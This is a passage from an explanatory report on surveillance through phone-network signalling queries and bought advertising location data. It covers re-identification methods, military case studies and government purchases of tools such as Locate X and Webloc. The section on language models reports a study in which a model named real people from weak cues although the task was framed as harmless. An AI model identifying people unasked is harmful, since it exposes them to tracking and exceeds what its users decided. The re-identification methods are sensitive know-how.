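| Operators whose identities the sender apparently forged | AIS (Thailand), China Unicom | Plus (Poland), Sunrise (Switzerland), Inwi (Morocco), Econet (Lesotho), MTC (Namibia), Movitel (Mozambique) |

In November 2024, STA1 targeted a well-known company executive whose Middle Eastern operator described the number as belonging to a "VVIP". Over about four hours, STA1 tried to locate the phone using the identities of eleven operators, switching between SS7 and Diameter. Miller and Lange report no success. The group's other targets were customers of operators in countries including Thailand, Norway, Bangladesh and South Africa.

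After one ordinary query, STA2 also sent a text message, hidden from the phone's owner, that instructed the SIM card to report which cell the phone was using. The security company Enea had described this technique, known as SIMjacker, in 2019. The firewall blocked the message and the Diameter queries that followed. The message came from an address belonging to Telenabler, a Swedish company that Citizen Lab had already named in 2023 as a source of tracking. Attacks continued despite the publicity, with over 1,700 more coming from the same address between October 2023 and April 2025.

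The totals in the table count attempts, and the report does not show how many succeeded. They come from networks with firewalls that recorded the attempts, so they leave out unprotected networks, where a query was most likely to work. STA2's total is also less certain because it includes past activity from the group's addresses, and more than one customer may have used a leased address.

Citizen Lab wrote to the three operators through which the Diameter queries appeared to enter. Nagar (2026), 019Mobile's head of IT and security, replied in *Questions regarding Citizen Lab Report* that neither the company nor the larger Israeli operator that handles its roaming recognised the equipment names in the logs. The larger operator added that its systems would have rejected such messages. Citizen Lab did not change its conclusions. It had found that 019Mobile's network was reachable from the international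 exchange, but the equipment names were missing from the exchange's directory. The evidence linking the queries to 019Mobile is therefore weaker than the evidence for Tango Networks, whose equipment name was listed there. Commsrisk criticised Nagar's assurance that 019Mobile's customers were not at risk, arguing that the people at risk are other operators' customers.

Sure, which bought Airtel Jersey in late 2024, dated its reply 22 April 2026, the day before the report came out, but Citizen Lab received it only after publication. In *Enquiry regarding Diameter protocol signalling* (2026), Sure's chief executive wrote that the company leases signalling services to a few providers for purposes such as fraud detection, but not "directly or knowingly" for tracking people. He said Sure was investigating and had told the regulators. Sure Guernsey had used the same phrase in 2020, when the Bureau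 asked about Rayzone. The phrase does not rule out tracking by a lessee or a lessee's customer.

Tango Networks had not replied when the report was published. It took over its network code in 2022 from Limitless Mobile UK, a dissolved company. *10 threat actors targeting telecom companies*, a 2023 presentation by the operator POST Luxembourg, lists an industry alert about coordinated SS7 and Diameter tracking from "Limitless Mobile". If the alert concerned the same code, parts of the industry knew of the problem by 2023.

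Miller and Lange do not blame a specific government or vendor. Attribution is difficult because a query sent from a leased address carries the identity of the operator that leases it out, some identities were forged, and one vendor's system may serve many governments. CyberScoop's *Surveillance campaigns use commercial surveillance tools to exploit long-known telecom vulnerabilities* quotes Ron Deibert, Citizen Lab's director, calling the senders "ghost operators." Miller and Lange still think a commercial system working for state intelligence is likely, given the operations' cost, duration and spread of targets. That is reasonable, although a large intelligence service with its own access could leave similar traces.

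Miller and Lange come closest to naming a company in the case of STA2, where they see "clear links" to Fink Telecom Services. Some of their evidence is that Fink's addresses and those in the STA2 group were active on the same days. This is weak evidence by itself, because STA2 averaged more than ten attempts a day and would have overlapped with any busy tracker. The similar equipment names are better evidence because they match a format in Fink's own filings, but Miller and Lange accept that someone could have forged them.

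### Advertising data and signalling queries compared

| | Advertising data | Signalling queries |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier needed | None to search a place; an advertising ID or similar to follow one phone | A phone number or the subscriber number on the SIM card |
| Precision | From a few metres to a whole city | Usually one cell, from about a kilometre across in cities to far more in the countryside |
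| Delay | Almost none for a bidder while an ad loads; often a day or more through resellers | Seconds, though the reply may give the last known cell |
| History | Often months, with long gaps | None before the first query |
| Bulk or single person | Bulk, which a buyer can narrow to one device | Usually one person; bulk is possible for an operator or a state that controls one |
| Who could block it | The user, app developers, Apple and Google, ad exchanges | The operators at both ends and the carriers between them; the user only by switching off the phone |

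Advertising data is more useful than signalling queries for finding targets, because a buyer can start with a place. An analyst can draw a line around a suspected base, list the devices that appeared inside it and look back at where they came from. A signalling query starts with a phone number, so the analyst must already know whose phone to look for.

A network query is better than advertising data for tracking a known person on the move, because it doesn't depend on the phone loading an ad. Within seconds, it can show that a commander has left the capital. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab has spoken to the Financial Times about attempts to track American personnel through mobile networks during the Iran war. Repeated queries can also reveal a person's pattern of life, but only from the day the queries begin. First Wap's customers set its software to locate some phones every hour.

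A cell is too large an area to aim a weapon at. In a city it may contain thousands of people, so a drone crew can use the result to decide where to look but not which building to hit. An accurate, recent advertising record can identify the building, but the buyer may have to wait hours or days for one.

Swapping SIM cards lets a fighter escape network queries about his old number but does not change his smartphone's advertising ID. Queries also risk alerting the target's operator, as happened with the executive in November 2024, whereas a phone's owner cannot tell that someone has bought its records from a broker. An army could use a broker's file to learn where an officer sleeps and a query to check that he is in that part of the city tonight, but only if it knew that the phone number and the advertising ID belonged to the same phone.

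## From device records to named people and daily routines

Brokers usually sell location records under an advertising ID, without a name. Some brokers also sell tables that link advertising IDs to names, home addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Datastream Group, a broker in Florida, advertised "internet advertising data coupled with hashed emails, cookies, and mobile location data", as Cox and Mehrotra reported in *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel* (2025). A hashed email is a code computed from an email address. It is hard to turn back into the address, but anyone who already has the address can compute the same code and look for it in the data.

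A buyer without such a table can start from the phone's movements. A phone's usual location at night is probably its owner's home, and its usual location on weekdays is probably a workplace. Thees, Müller and Templ built software that follows this reasoning, which they describe in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026). The software sorts a phone's records into grid cells of about 111 by 76 metres, picks the busiest, then divides it into cells of about 11 by 8 metres and picks the busiest again. It converts this spot to a street address and checks a public register for the building type. If the building is a single-family house, a telephone directory may give the name. In a large apartment block, the home address alone leaves too many candidates, and the software may stop without identifying anyone. If a few households share a building, the workplace can help, for instance when only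 one resident appears on the website of an employer near the phone's daytime location.

Not long ago, attempts to name people from location records rarely worked. In a 2007 experiment that Thees and colleagues summarise, John Krumm took two weeks of GPS records from 172 drivers, estimated where each one lived and looked up the addresses in a free online directory. He named about 5 percent of the drivers. The conversion from coordinates to addresses was poor, and the directory had no entry for 43 percent of the addresses the drivers gave.

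### Why a few sightings are enough

An analyst can also start with a known person who was seen at certain places and times, and look for a device that was there too. Suppose the data covers N devices, and each observation of the person matches a fraction p of them. If the observations are independent, about N × pᵏ devices will match k observations by chance. With 10 million devices and p = 1/1,000, about 10,000 devices would match one observation by chance, and about 10 would match two. The expected number matching three is 0.01, so a device that fits all three is unlikely to be a coincidence.

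A device recorded at all three places may still not be the person's phone. Location files have long gaps and cover only part of the population, so the person's phone may be missing altogether. If there is only a 1 percent chance that the file records the phone at all three places, a coincidental match is about as likely as a true one.

Real movements aren't independent either. Suppose an observer sees a soldier at a large base at night and in the base's canteen the next morning. If half of the 10,000 phones on the base overnight are also in the canteen, the second sighting leaves 5,000 candidates instead of 10. A visit to a dentist two towns away might leave only one. The most useful observations come from parts of a person's life that other people don't share. Knowing both a person's home and workplace, for example, narrows the candidates a lot because few people who live in the same street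 also work in the same office.

In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the records of 1.5 million mobile phone users, using the nearest antenna as each phone's position. Four randomly chosen points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of the users. According to *The tradeoff between the utility and risk of location data* (2019), such points are easy to find in outside sources, for example in a few location-tagged tweets. Thees and colleagues report that a later study of a country-scale dataset singled out up to 93 percent of people with four points. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi examined 100,000 users in Japan and found that one point singled out about 13 percent, two about 97 percent and three nearly everyone.

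The publisher of the Japanese data had tried to prevent this by hiding the real coordinates and dates. Mishra and colleagues recovered both. They compared the density of the records with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities and found a close match in Nagoya. Then they looked for weekdays on which people moved as they do at weekends. They found five, which matched the public holidays in only one 75-day period since 2015, beginning on 15 September 2019. One unusually quiet Saturday was the day of Typhoon Hagibis. A broker's customer doesn't need to do any of this, because brokers sell the coordinates and times unaltered.

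Singling out a device is easier in a test than in practice. De Montjoye's team drew its four points from the same records it was searching, so they always matched exactly. An outside clue rarely does. A witness may remember the wrong hour, or the phone may have recorded nothing until its owner had moved on. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes an evaluation of seven methods for linking records to people, in which the best got only about 20 percent right. The evaluators attributed much of the shortfall to mismatches in place and time. The 95 percent figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how many people a buyer could find.

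### Phones that move together

In 2020 the NSA warned military personnel that location data could expose "otherwise unknown associations between users and locations". The reasoning used to identify one person also works for groups. Two strangers may well be in the same café at the same time, but they are much less likely to share a barracks, a motorway and a border crossing in the same week. A dozen phones that leave a base within minutes of each other and stay close for 200 kilometres are probably in a convoy. If phones from one base later gather in another country, they probably belong to a deployed unit. Bodyguards' phones can reveal the home of someone who carries no phone. A few devices that take turns near one house, and travel together whenever a particular car leaves it, suggest that somebody important lives there.

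Commercial data is seldom complete enough to show a convoy's whole trip, so an analyst is more likely to see its phones at both ends than on the road. Passengers on the same train also travel together, so one shared trip is weak evidence that people belong to the same group.

In AdExchanger's *How US Intelligence Agencies Buy And Use Programmatic Data For Surveillance*, Mike Yeagley, a contractor who acquired commercial data for American intelligence agencies, described how the agencies used such associations. Terrorists had stopped using mobile phones after learning that the agencies were intercepting their calls, he said, but their wives, children and drivers still carried devices. The agencies tracked those devices by their advertising IDs. When IDs seen at earlier safe houses all turned up at a new address, analysts took it to be another safe house.

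Yeagley was an early promoter of the technique, and he gives no dates, numbers or specific cases. The inference is plausible, but a family wedding would produce much the same pattern. If an armed force attacked a house it had found this way, the phones it had tracked there would belong to relatives and employees.

Analysts can also work out what a site is for from when phones arrive and leave. An office fills in the morning and empties in the evening, while barracks hold phones overnight. A guarded depot might have a small, steady number of devices, with one group replacing another at the same hours every day. Banning phones inside a site does not remove all of these signs. The Record reported that journalists could recognise intelligence sites in Germany from phones in the car parks and at the entrances.

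### The cement factory in Syria

The contractor's 2016 demonstration to the Joint Special Operations Command resulted from an accidental discovery. According to Tau, who interviewed former employees, the company PlanetRisk was building a tool to follow refugees from Syria to Europe and the United States, using data from weather, gaming and dating apps. It hoped to sell the tool to American counterterrorism officials. Its analysts noticed that some phones in the data had travelled from military facilities in the United States, through countries such as Canada or Turkey, to the Lafarge cement factory in northern Syria. Nobody had publicly disclosed that American forces were using the factory.

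A press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target US Servicemembers*, instead says the phones started at bases in the Middle East. Both accounts may be right, since troops on their way to Syria could have stopped at bases in the region.

PlanetRisk's analysts could also follow the soldiers on patrol. Former employees told Tau that this exposed units to attack, and that the company raised its concerns with American officials. Yeagley was PlanetRisk's vice president for global defence at the time.

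The Wall Street Journal later repeated the exercise with different data, so its findings did not rely on PlanetRisk's word. A commercial data company that normally did corporate research gave the Journal records from 2017 and 2018 for devices that had been at the factory. Some had earlier appeared at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas or Camp Buehring, a desert outpost in Kuwait. They later reappeared in the United States, often at private houses. A hostile intelligence service could have used that company's records alone to trace soldiers from a secret site in Syria to their home addresses.

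### The German dataset

A much larger test came in 2024, when the German news site netzpolitik.org and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) obtained a file of location data from Germany. They found the seller, Datastream, through Datarade, a Berlin-based online data marketplace. The file was a free sample for a subscription that cost about $14,000 a month, according to Meineck and Dachwitz in *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security*. Datastream promised subscribers the locations of millions of phones worldwide, almost in real time. The sample did not show whether delivery was that fast, because its records were from the end of 2023.

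The dataset held 3.6 billion coordinates and up to 11 million advertising IDs. Meineck and Dachwitz write that the records covered about two months, while Cox and Mehrotra give one month. The journalists found that some of the identifiers and timestamps were wrong. These errors may explain the difference, and they also mean that the number of phones was probably below 11 million.

In November 2024 the American magazine WIRED joined them in publishing findings from the file about military bases. They found up to 189 devices at Büchel, a German air base that reportedly stores as many as 15 American nuclear weapons, and up to 1,257 at the Grafenwöhr training area, where thousands of American troops are stationed. The records don't show whether each phone belonged to a soldier, a contractor or a visitor, but the phones' routes were strong clues. Sherman told the Senate that phones went from American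 barracks to work buildings, Italian restaurants, grocery stores and bars, and that four travelled from Ramstein Air Base to brothels.

Such a trip is more useful for blackmail than for an attack. heise online's *Media research* mentions the possibility of blackmail, and also that a foreign service could try to recruit tradespeople with access to secure areas. Ordinary trips matter more for an attack because they show where and when soldiers gather outside the gates.

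The journalists identified the owners of several phones through simple online searches. In some cases, a telephone directory listed the person's home address and the person had named their employer on social media. The journalists identified an employee of a German intelligence service and a senior official who dealt with security at a federal ministry. The Record describes an official of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, whose phone data linked a home address to American bases that the official visited regularly. BR connected the official with a windowless BND field office known as "the Tin Can", which the NSA had also used.

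Germany's defence ministry told the journalists it was "very likely" that every member of the armed forces faced this risk, both at work and in private life. It reported no technical remedy. The defence and interior ministries said they regularly warned staff about the danger, and the Pentagon urged service members to remember their training.

Nobody outside the trade knows for certain who collected the data. When Senator Wyden's office demanded an explanation, Datastream said it had obtained the data "legitimately from a respected third-party provider, Eskimi.com". Eskimi, a Lithuanian advertising technology company, denied this. Its chief executive, Vytautas Paukstys, told reporters that the company had never had a commercial relationship with Datastream and was not a data broker. Datastream's lawyer would not name the source to journalists, citing a confidentiality agreement, although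 the company had already named one to the senator. The lawyer also said that the data was meant for advertising and never for resale, which is hard to reconcile with the subscription offer.

WIRED changed its headline to reflect the Lithuanian company Eskimi's denial, but CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* still presents Eskimi's role as a fact. The only public evidence for that role is a statement by a broker that had good reason to attribute the data to someone else. Lithuania's data protection authority said in early 2025 that it was gathering information but not investigating Eskimi, and Google said Eskimi was still an authorised buyer in its advertising system. The file clearly came from the commercial market, but its original collector is best treated as unknown.

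The journalists later collected more samples. By July 2026 they had analysed 13.5 billion location records, according to a report by the German data protection association DVD (2026) on a talk by Ingo Dachwitz of netzpolitik.org. Dachwitz said the companies must have known they were giving the data to journalists.

### Lists of service members

The German journalists had to look up names one at a time, but a buyer can get Americans' names in bulk. A Duke University team showed this in a year-long project funded by the US Military Academy at West Point. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues describe contacting 12 American brokers and buying data from three. To see whether brokers would treat a foreign customer differently, they made some purchases through a website with an American address and others through a .asia site with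 a Singaporean IP address.

The three brokers sold to both buyers. Prices ranged from 12 to 32 cents a person for lists of roughly 5,000 to 15,000 people. The .asia buyer paid about $1,260, or 25 cents a person, for one list of 5,048 people around Fort Bragg, two bases in Virginia and the Washington area. The list included their names, home addresses, net worth, credit ratings and religion, and the number and ages of their children.

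Brokers vetted the buyer inconsistently. One broker said it would have to verify the team's identity unless the team paid by bank transfer instead of credit card. The team paid by transfer and got the data. Two others refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company, and a location data broker said it would not sell records from around military sites.

Other brokers did offer location data, but the team did not buy any, so the study does not show that anyone has matched the lists to phones. Matching them would be simple, though. If a phone is regularly at an officer's listed address overnight, the buyer has a probable name for the phone and details about the rest of the household. The phone could equally belong to the officer's wife or teenage son, and the buyer would need its daytime movements to tell whose it is.

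### What language models add

Tracing a phone to a named person can take an experienced analyst hours. Thees and colleagues tested whether AI agents, language models that can search the web and choose their next steps without help, could do it. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone records around each person's real home and workplace. Using public sources, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named 18 of the 43, taking an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 each. The researchers' own searches had shown that only 25 of the volunteers could be named, so the agents identified 72 percent of those.

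This is far above Krumm's 5 percent, but the two results are not directly comparable because Krumm used real drivers' records. The simulated records included gaps and errors modelled on a real broker's file, but every volunteer had a clear home cluster. Employers' websites listed 33 of the 43 by name, which would be unusual for special forces or intelligence staff. The test was harder than real life in one respect, because the researchers invented the leisure stops and the agents could not use a real visit to a football club or a church.

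At the same price, running the agents on all 12,313 devices that the journalists found around military sites in Germany would cost about $27,600. The success rate would probably be lower than in Switzerland, and it would vary with rank and family life. Hundreds of soldiers may sleep in the same barracks, and nobody can tell from a directory which of them owns a particular phone. Even a better model would need other evidence to identify the owner. An officer who lives with a family in a detached house off base is much easier to name.

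The agents also have to avoid naming the wrong person. In the Swiss test, they gave 19 names and got one wrong. That is a good result, but with so few cases the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

Other studies have tested language models on text, which matters here because people write about where they live, work and travel. Just Security explains that older software mostly linked datasets through a shared identifier such as a phone number, whereas a language model can compare what people have written. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and had models look for the same people among about 89,000 users of the discussion site Hacker News, after removing names and other direct identifiers. When set so that 99 percent of its matches were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the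 people, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates. A simple search for similar profiles found only 4.4 percent at the same level of accuracy. Performance falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. When 90 percent of its matches were correct, the system found 68 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would find 27 percent among 100 million. These users had all publicly linked their two accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

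A model may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports a controlled test in which Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the researchers had presented the task as harmless. When they asked outright for an identification, GPT-5 was right in 19 of 20. An analyst who asks only for a summary of a file could therefore get a name back without having decided that the evidence justified looking for one.

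How much that name can be trusted depends on the system as well as the model. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. Thees and colleagues designed their agents to stop when the evidence was thin, and the agents were sometimes too cautious. In two cases they found the right name but withheld it because they could not confirm the workplace or were unsure of the address. An intelligence service could relax those checks to get more names, but it would also get more wrong ones.

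## How governments and armed forces buy location data

Government agencies usually buy location data from a contractor and don't deal with the companies that collected it. The contractor licenses a search tool or a feed of records to the agency, often for a year at a time. It also maintains the supply, for example by finding a replacement when a broker loses access to an app.

Agencies can buy location records directly or pay for a search tool built on them, which can cost more and allow less. Locate X, Babel Street's phone-tracking product, runs on Venntel's data. In an internal document quoted in Motherboard's *Military Unit That Conducts Drone Strikes Bought Location Data From Ordinary Apps*, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security wrote that Babel Street offered the data "at a greater cost and with significant constraints on data access", while Venntel gave "broad and uncontrolled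 access to the underlying dataset", which drew on 80,000 apps. An agency with its own data scientists can do more with the records, but the tool suits analysts who want to search a map without writing code.

### What an analyst can ask

A former Babel Street employee described Locate X to Cox. The user draws a shape on a map, sees every device the company has data on in that area, and can then pick one to see where else it has been. The tool shows no names, but the employee said "we could absolutely deanonymize a person". Babel Street did not limit the number of searches, and it warned customers that locations might be wrong.

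More is public about Webloc, a similar tool now sold by the American company Penlink. Christl and colleagues obtained a 2021 proposal to police in El Salvador, a set of technical specifications in Vietnamese and release notes from 2022. According to these documents, an analyst can ask:

- Which devices were in this area during a given period?
- Which devices were in both of these areas?
- Where has this device been, and where does it usually spend the day and the night?
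- Which other devices have been to the same places?

Webloc can also send an alert when a monitored device appears in a new place or when a new device enters a monitored area. The alert may be late because the data was updated only every four to 24 hours.

The clearest examples of these searches come from American police. A Texas sheriff told the Texas Observer that an analyst had used Webloc to find six phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a shop named on a receipt. He did not say whether this led to an arrest. Police in Tucson, Arizona, searched for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries, and found an apartment that the same phones returned to after each crime. An army could use the same kind of search to find phones that had been at two rocket launch sites.

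According to a US Navy contract document, Webloc could also import "cellular data dumps", which probably means records from telephone operators. An analyst using this feature would see bought data mixed with data that a state had obtained by other means.

### How the Pentagon began buying

Byron Tau's *How the Pentagon Learned to Use Targeted Ads to Find Its Targets* (2024) traces the American military's interest in commercial location data to about 2015. Mike Yeagley, the contractor who later demonstrated the technique to special operations commanders, was then working for PlaceIQ, a location data company that the CIA's venture capital arm had invested in. PlaceIQ would sell the government software but not data, so Yeagley took the idea to the contractor PlanetRisk.

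PlanetRisk bought a test file on the Syrian city of Aleppo from UberMedia. UberMedia saved location data from advertising auctions and resold it, which broke the rules of most exchanges. Nobody knew whether a besieged city would produce any advertising data, but the file for December 2015 contained data from 168,786 devices. Yeagley had told UberMedia that the data was for work with a humanitarian organisation, but the client was a defence contractor doing research for the Pentagon.

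Pentagon research offices then paid about $600,000 for a demonstration tool called Locomotive. According to Poulson, a journalist who interviewed Yeagley, Locomotive later became VISR ("Virtual Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance"), a programme for the Joint Special Operations Command. UberMedia usually updated its data about once a day, but some records were only 15 or 30 minutes old. The team could follow Vladimir Putin's movements through phones it believed belonged to his drivers, guards and aides.

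An analyst using Locomotive could also easily suspect the wrong person. One phone kept moving between Syria and the West, as the phone of an Islamic State recruit or an aid worker might. The team concluded that the owner was probably an aid worker only after finding that the phone had also been to United Nations facilities and a refugee camp.

### What the US military bought

Most of the evidence on later purchases consists of contracts and short official statements. These show that the armed forces bought location data or tools for searching it, but contain much less information about how the forces used them. None of the records below connects bought data to a particular strike.

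| Buyer | Product or seller | What the record shows about use |
|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command, 2020 | Locate X | Use in unspecified missions abroad |
| Unnamed military customers, 2020 | X-Mode, through defence contractors | Nothing beyond the sale |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, by January 2021 | Data bought by another agency with its funding | Five approvals to search data on US devices |
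| 132d Wing, Iowa Air National Guard, reported in 2021 | Locate X | Planned use in unspecified missions abroad |
| Office of Naval Intelligence, 2021 | Webloc | Nothing beyond the purchase |
| Army Space and Missile Defense Command, 2022 | Webloc | Nothing beyond the purchase |
| A section of the Navy | nContext | Nothing beyond the purchase |

**Special Operations Command.** In April 2020 the command paid around $90,600 for "additional software licenses" for Locate X and a text analysis product, according to procurement records that Cox found. The word "additional" suggests it already had some licenses. A spokesman, Commander Tim Hawkins, confirmed the purchase and said the command used the software to support "mission requirements overseas". That could mean planning a raid or checking whether the command's own troops were exposed. Axios' *U.S. military buys app tracking data from private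 services* (2020) described the data as "real-time", but its source, Cox's report, did not establish how recent the data was.

**X-Mode and Muslim Pro.** X-Mode paid developers to put its SDK in their apps. An app with 50,000 daily users in the United States could earn $1,500 a month. Cox recorded the traffic of the prayer app Muslim Pro and found that it sent X-Mode the phone's location and model, the name of its Wi-Fi network, and the time. X-Mode's website had listed two defence contractors, Sierra Nevada Corporation and Systems & Technology Research, among its partners. In September 2020, X-Mode's lawyers told Senator Wyden's office that the company was selling data from phones in the United States to US military customers through defence contractors. They refused to name the contractors or the agencies.

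There is good evidence for each step by which data passed from the app to the military, but nobody has traced a Muslim Pro user's record through all of them. X-Mode said its work with such contractors was international and concerned counterterrorism, cybersecurity and predicting Covid-19 hotspots. Cox knew of no specific operation that had used the data. Muslim Pro stopped sharing data with X-Mode after the report, and several other developers said they had not known about the military customers.

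X-Mode later changed its name to Outlogic. Stewartson reproduces a list of subcontracts that includes Outlogic under the Defense Intelligence Agency and Venntel with the Air Force. The entries are evidence of business relationships, but they don't show which data the companies delivered.

The 132d Wing of the Iowa Air National Guard, based in Des Moines, bought a one-year subscription to Locate X for just over $35,000. The wing's Operations Group flies Reaper drones, and its stated mission includes surveillance and the "dynamic execution of targets". Major Katherine Headley, a spokeswoman, told Motherboard that the product would support "our federal mission requirements overseas" but declined to say exactly how.

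The link to drone strikes is therefore a reasonable inference from what the unit does. But the wing also has cyber and medical units and an Intelligence Group that produces surveillance and mapping for others, so the subscription may have gone to analysts who had no part in any strike. Christl and colleagues mention a purchase by "a U.S. military unit that conducts drone strikes", which is accurate but easy to misread as saying that the unit used the data for strikes.

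**The Navy and nContext.** A section of the Navy bought access to a tool that provided "global" data through nContext, which looks like an ordinary advertising company but belongs to the defense contractor Sierra Nevada. 404 Media's *The Navy Bought 'Global' Surveillance Data Through Adtech Company* is based on the contract, which does not specify the kind of data. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that nContext was part of a supply chain that carried phone location data to the US government, so the tool probably provided location data.

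Sierra Nevada's record is a reason for caution about the conclusions contractors draw from location data. According to Cox, the company was behind a widely discredited report that used such data to conclude that something had disrupted the Wuhan Institute of Virology in October 2019.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in a paper sent on 15 January 2021 that it was funding another agency's purchases of smartphone location data. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data* quotes the paper as it appears in a declassified intelligence report. The Wall Street Journal identified the source of the data as a programme of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps.

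The data covered the whole world, and the supplier did not mark which records were American. The DIA identified those itself and moved them to a separate database. Staff could search that database only with approval from the agency's general counsel, oversight office and senior leadership, which they had received five times in two and a half years. The low number is some evidence of restraint toward Americans, but it does not show how often analysts searched for phones abroad, which matters more for military targeting.

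At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Wyden asked the agency's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, whether it was still buying Americans' location data. Adams answered that all its purchases of commercially available information went through legal channels and followed the law. He did not say whether the location data purchases continued, so the 2021 paper remains the agency's clearest public account of them. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, said at the same hearing that the bureau buys commercially available information and had gained "some valuable intelligence" from it, but he did not specify location data.

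### Webloc's customers

Cobwebs Technologies, an Israeli company founded by former members of special forces and intelligence units, introduced Webloc in 2020 and merged with Penlink in 2023. Customers normally buy Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a tool for searching social media and the web.

The 2021 proposal to El Salvador's police offered data from 500 million devices, and a 2023 document from an American contract lists three years of historical data. These are a seller's figures. The first counts any device seen at least once in a month, and one sighting a month would reveal little about the owner's routine. Christl and colleagues could not determine where Penlink gets its data today or how much of the world the data covers.

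American buyers include police departments, among them those of Los Angeles and Elk Grove, California, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which bought licences for Tangles and Webloc worth up to $2.3 million for the year from September 2025. The Office of Naval Intelligence bought annual Webloc licences in 2021, and the Army Space and Missile Defense Command followed in 2022 through a large contract with the defence company SAIC. The Navy's document says Webloc can be used to find connections in people's "virtual and physical patterns of life", which describes what the product can do, not necessarily how the Navy used it.

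El Salvador's police bought Webloc and two related products for $680,000 in December 2020 and used them for about a year. In Hungary, the investigative site VSquare found that domestic intelligence had used Webloc since at least 2022. In March 2026, the Hungarian government placed a new order that included six Webloc licences, buying them through an intermediary that reportedly inflated the cost by up to 100 percent. Christl and colleagues call Hungary's use of Webloc the first confirmed use of ad-based surveillance in Europe.

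The evidence on Israel is weaker. According to their LinkedIn profiles, three people received Webloc training in 2022 and 2024 while working for the Israeli military. A sample screen in the El Salvador proposal shows the movements of 103 people in a Tel Aviv neighbourhood, so the data covered at least part of Israel. Christl and colleagues know of no confirmed deployment in Israel. The training suggests that the military had access to Webloc or was considering it, but does not show for what purpose.

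Christl and colleagues also sent 96 freedom of information requests to authorities in 14 countries and to six European Union bodies. No agency confirmed using Webloc. Of 44 British police forces, five replied that they held no relevant information and 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. The 39 refusals are weak evidence of its use, because a central police unit had given forces a standard reply. The Home Office's answer is more suggestive, because it denied having products from five competing vendors but would not say whether it had Webloc.

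Europol, the EU's police agency, admitted holding documents about its access to Tangles and Webloc but refused to release them. The documents may not include a contract. In May 2025 one of Europol's data protection officials described stopping a purchase from an unnamed Israeli intelligence vendor. Most of the requests went to police and immigration authorities, so they revealed little about Europe's armed forces. The Dutch defence ministry, one of the few military bodies asked, refused on national security grounds.

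Penlink replied that the findings appeared to rest on inaccurate information or a misunderstanding of how the company has operated since the 2023 merger. It said Christl and colleagues had listed countries where it does no business and products that no longer exist, but it did not name the countries or products. It also said Webloc now holds only locations tied to device identifiers, without age, gender or interests. Christl and colleagues could not verify this, and a Penlink brochure from 2025 advertises "demographic insights". The dispute matters for privacy law, but a military analyst needs only the locations and identifiers to find a base or a routine.

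### Echo and the tracking of Starlink users

Rayzone, the Israeli company that sells phone tracking through telephone networks, also sells governments an ad-based system called Echo. Bloomberg found that Rayzone had posed as a prospective advertiser to get data through a demand-side platform, the software advertisers use to bid in auctions, according to IAPP's *Cyber intelligence company purchases physical location data to resell to governments*. Rayzone also got data from companies that trade in it.

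In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the companies Rayzone and TargetTeam were selling tools to locate and sometimes identify users of Starlink, the satellite internet service. Starlink does not run through national telephone networks, so a state can't find Starlink users by querying or tapping an operator. That has made it valuable to Ukrainian naval drone crews, Israeli soldiers in Gaza, Iranian protesters and smugglers.

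Former employees of Rayzone and another Israeli intelligence company founded TargetTeam, which is based in Cyprus. It demonstrated its system, Stargetz, to an unidentified client in Vienna. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, reports that the screen showed one million Starlink terminals, supposedly connecting 5.5 million devices, and appeared to update every six minutes. The company said it had identified the devices or users behind about 200,000 of the terminals, which would be roughly 2 percent of Starlink's nine million subscribers in 2025. In one example, an account with a Mexican phone number was operating from Pakistan and often travelling to Iran. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

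Neither company has disclosed how its tool works. Both say they do not hack Starlink or intercept its traffic, and both also sell ad-based surveillance, so their tools probably use advertising data. PPC Land describes how this could work. When a phone connected through a Starlink terminal loads an ad in an app, the resulting bid request can contain the phone's advertising ID, its position and a Starlink internet address. A buyer who collects enough of these requests can locate the terminal and link it to nearby phones. A salesman said this would work even on a vessel that had switched off its tracking signal, because the crew would still go online for porn and TikTok.

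An army that finds a terminal could also find the unit that uses it, though the report names no military customer. The companies have not explained their methods, so the source of their data is unknown, but it probably includes advertising data. TargetTeam also has a tool called VPNz, meant to identify people who hide their internet address behind a virtual private network, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus based company builds tech to reveal identities of Starlink users* (2026). Rayzone sells its Starlink tool alongside Echo and feeds the results of both into one data fusion platform. Israel's defence ministry oversees the company's sales.

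### Why governments buy

Price is one attraction of commercial location data. UberMedia offered PlanetRisk a feed of every phone it could collect data on, anywhere in the world, for a few hundred thousand dollars a month. In a passage quoted on the blog Pixel Envy, Tau compares this price with the US intelligence budget, which was $62.7 billion in 2020. At $300,000 a month, the feed would have cost about 0.006 percent of that budget. A single unit can subscribe to a search tool for far less, as the Iowa wing did.

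Buying is also quick, although the records may be a day old or more. As soon as a subscription starts, an agency can search months or years of past movements without first gaining access to a phone or network.

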